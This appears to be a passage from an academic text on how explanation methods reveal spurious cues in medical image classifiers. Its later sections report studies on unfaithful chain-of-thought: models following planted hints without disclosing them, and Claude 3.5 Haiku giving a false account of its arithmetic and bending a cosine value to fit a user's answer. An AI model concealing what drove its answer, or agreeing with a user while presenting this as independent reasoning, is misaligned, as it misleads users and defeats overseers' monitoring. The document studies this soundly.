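A hospital that suspects detector C of relying on a marker can switch the markers on some films and see whether the verdicts change. Without a specific suspicion, it won't know what to switch, but it could map which parts of a film influence the output or examine the network's internal activity. With a language model, people can also read the reasons the model gives, though these may not match how it reached its answer.

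### How a highlighting method works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the explanation tool that Durán discusses. To explain a verdict on an X-ray, LIME divides the film into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the film, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the detector's output f for every copy. It then looks for a simple formula g that imitates those outputs:

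g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible in the copy and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original film. LIME also limits how many patches can have a weight, so that people can understand the result. It highlights the patches that most support the verdict.

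Suppose C outputs 1 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy", and the film has a marker. The output is 1 whenever the marker's patch is visible and 0 whenever it is greyed out, so LIME gives that patch a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. For detector A, LIME would give the weight to patches of lung.

Other methods use the network's own calculations. The gradient method computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM does something similar for larger regions, using one of the network's last layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each earlier layer, working back to the pixels.

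LIME can only find cues located in particular patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. The differences in sharpness and contrast throughout the COVIDx images would be hard to find for the same reason.

### Huskies, wolves and hidden lettering

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The team made the classifier bad on purpose to see whether people would notice. Grote and colleagues leave this out when they retell the case, so the snow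 rule can sound like a fault found in an ordinary model.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten answers, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

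That is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, and the two errors were conflict cases that had already pointed many participants towards it. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

The team also ran an experiment with a flaw that nobody had planted. A classifier separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. The team removed many such words and trained a second classifier, which scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on web pages about the same two subjects (69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the first). People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking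 the better classifier when they saw explanations of both, even though the worse one had scored higher on the held-out posts.

Highlighting has also exposed cues in models that learn without labels. Developers train small classifiers on the general image representations these models learn, so one flaw can spread to many systems. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied PubMedCLIP, one such model for medical images. They combined 2,597 films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from the online Covid-19 collection, much as the makers of the early detectors had done. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH film correctly, but it wrongly diagnosed Covid-19 in 40% of the patients in the online collection who didn't have it.

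The team then used a version of LRP that takes two images and shows which pairs of features make the model treat them as similar. In the examples they show, the model treated pairs of films of Covid-19 patients as similar because both films had lettering. The team found this without needing to know where the films came from. A related general-purpose model, CLIP, relied partly on a logo to recognise garbage trucks. When the team added the logo to every picture in a test on types of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

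They also found that a simple program for spotting manufacturing defects relied partly on very fine detail in the background of its images, which people would probably never notice. When they resized the images with a better method, which smooths out such detail, the program went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%.

### Maps that don't depend on what the model learned

A saliency map can look convincing while having little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained values with random ones, layer by layer, and made new maps at each step. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even after all the trained values were gone. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces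 outlines without using a trained model.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested five methods, including two forms of LRP, on networks that distinguish cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. But all five methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, including those trained without it. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

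This weakens Kauffmann and colleagues' maps as evidence, since lettering also stands out from its surroundings, but it doesn't affect their accuracy tests. A highlighted watermark isn't always a sign of a fault, because a good network may have to detect a watermark to discount it.

The husky study showed that people can recognise an obvious cue on a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers, and warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied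 on a spurious cue.

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted images (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of chosen concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made participants more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, so someone has to think of the cue first. In separate tests, the team found that highlighting methods also raised false alarms, marking a hospital's tag on X-rays even when the network didn't use it.

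*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may be effective at finding unknown cues. Other researchers try to improve on inspecting single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) objects that most such analyses examine one image at a time and assume that people can see the cue, and it proposes an automated audit. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that summarizing many maps can reveal shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images.

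A map of one image can't highlight a cue that is missing from it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on an artificial patch and misclassified a picture without one. Grad-CAM could not reveal that the missing patch was the cause. The same problem arises whenever C misses an infection on an unmarked film, because LIME can grey out a marker but can't add one.

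Even a saliency map that reflects the model may not reveal which answers are wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two kinds of network on X-rays from an American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding. The team measured how strongly each map's highlighting concentrated on the chest. If misplaced highlighting were a sign of error, correct reports of a finding should have scored higher than false alarms.

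At the training hospital, the map score for one of the networks was higher for a random correct report than for a random false alarm 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The network's own confidence did better, at 65%. When the team added the map score to an error detector that already used confidence, the detector's area under the curve never rose by more than about 0.01. For the same network, a more concentrated map was slightly more likely to come with an error at the training hospital, but more likely to come with a correct report in Hanoi. An error detector tuned at the training hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi when it used the maps.

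Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm, like a correct report, rests on something in the chest that resembles disease. Similarly, if an old scar misleads the invented detector A, its map highlights the lungs, as it does when A is right. On marked films, C's map highlights the marker whether C is right or wrong. So a good map could help a hospital distinguish A from C, but would not help it find either detector's false alarms.

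### Changing the network's internal activity

Researchers can also change a network's internal activity while it processes an input. To test C, they could compare its activity on films with and without a marker, find the pattern that differs, and remove that pattern while C processes a marked film. If the verdict changes from "ill" to "healthy", and removing other patterns of the same size does not change it, the verdict depended on C's encoding of the marker. Kauffmann and colleagues used a similar technique to repair CLIP, removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text.

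Finding that a network encodes a feature doesn't show that the feature affects its answer, since a network retains much of the information in its input whether or not it uses it. In the invented mixed detector whose verdict always agrees with the marker, a probe would find the lung reading, but only an intervention would show that changing this reading from "ill" to "healthy" leaves the verdict the same.

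Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The team then replaced the activity of internal features representing Texas with activity representing California. The model now answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas. So the model had used an intermediate step about the state, and had not simply memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin". The team report that their methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

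Interventions can also mislead. When the marker and the lung reading disagree in the mixed detector, the marker counts for 19 to 1 and the lung reading for 3 to 1. If a researcher tripled the lung signal in log odds, it would count for 27 to 1 and the verdict would follow the lungs, which never happens on a real film. An intervention should therefore stay within the range of activity that real inputs produce. If intervening on a feature doesn't change the verdict, the network may still use that feature, because it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. And if a network stores features in superposition, removing one may damage others.

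### Planted hints

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that such reasoning is faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. If it were always faithful, people could read it to find out whether a model had used a shortcut.

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. The disclosure rate is then 25%. Some answers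 would have changed without the hint, so researchers also have to estimate how many switches were due to chance.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In that training, as in C's, a cue predicted the reward better than the real task did.

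Written reasoning may still be useful despite these figures. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to solve a hard problem or use a complicated hint. Researchers at METR argued in 2025 that the reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense.

Another test changes the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of Claude models in which researchers cut the models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same when the last steps are missing, those steps probably didn't produce it.

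Results also differ between models. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper also cites evidence that models can seem faithful while omitting key factors, and that some model families' reasoning is much easier to monitor than others'. The rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, are therefore a poor guide to later models.

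Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify each answer with a different argument. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. A single contradiction is weak evidence, because an erratic model like detector B would also contradict itself sometimes. A steady preference for "yes" across many pairs of questions is a better sign that something other than the stated argument determines the answers.

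Lindsey and colleagues compared some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated reasons with its internal activity. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. In another case, a user asked for help with a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and said he had got 4. The model gave a value for the cosine that would lead to 4, and the team traced this value to the user's answer.

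### What reliabilists can learn from internal evidence

For a process reliabilist, this evidence can help predict how often a system will be right in places where nobody has tested it, though it doesn't change how often the system is right. Grote and colleagues report the view that explanation methods are at best an additional plausibility check if developers have tested a model on data representative of the cases it will be used on. That seems right as long as the data remain representative, which they would not if the nurses in Hospital One changed their labelling.

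Grote and colleagues also warn that explanation methods can be wrong, disagree with one another and be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. A reliabilist should therefore ask how often a method correctly identifies what a detector uses. Suppose that half the detectors on the market follow markers, and that maps highlight the marker in 90% of those and in 80% of the rest. A highlighted marker then raises the probability that a detector follows it only from 50% to about 53%. If an intervention changed the verdict in 90% of the detectors that follow markers but only 5% of the others, a changed verdict would raise the probability to about 95%.

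Internal evidence is more directly relevant to virtue reliabilism, which evaluates a particular answer by the ability that produced it. The detector that reads the lungs on 60% of films and follows the marker on the rest is right about 1,900 of the 2,000 patients in Hospital One. It got 1,140 of those answers by reading the lungs and 760 by following the marker, but its score doesn't show which answers came from which method. An intervention on each film could separate them, and only the 1,140 could manifest a competence at diagnosis.

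Like the chicken sexers, Claude 3.5 Haiku could have a reliable way of adding even though it misdescribed its method. In the cosine example, however, the false account concealed that the model had taken its answer from the user. The answer would be right only if the user was, so a user who took the model's agreement as independent confirmation would be misled.

Such evidence matters to the doctor mainly as a possible defeater. If a reliable intervention shows that C depends on a marker, she has a strong reason to doubt C. A highlighted marker on a map is a much weaker reason, particularly if she knows that such maps also highlight markers in detectors that don't use them. If she doesn't know this, the map may lead her to give up justified trust in detector A.

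A model's written reasoning is even weaker evidence when it is reassuring. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of all cases, mentions it in 25% of those, and never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If its reasoning mentions the hint, the model certainly used it, but if the hint goes unmentioned, the probability that the model used it falls only from 50% to about 43%. A doctor with grounds to suspect that a note in the patient's file swayed the model can't dismiss that suspicion just because the written reasoning discusses only the lungs.
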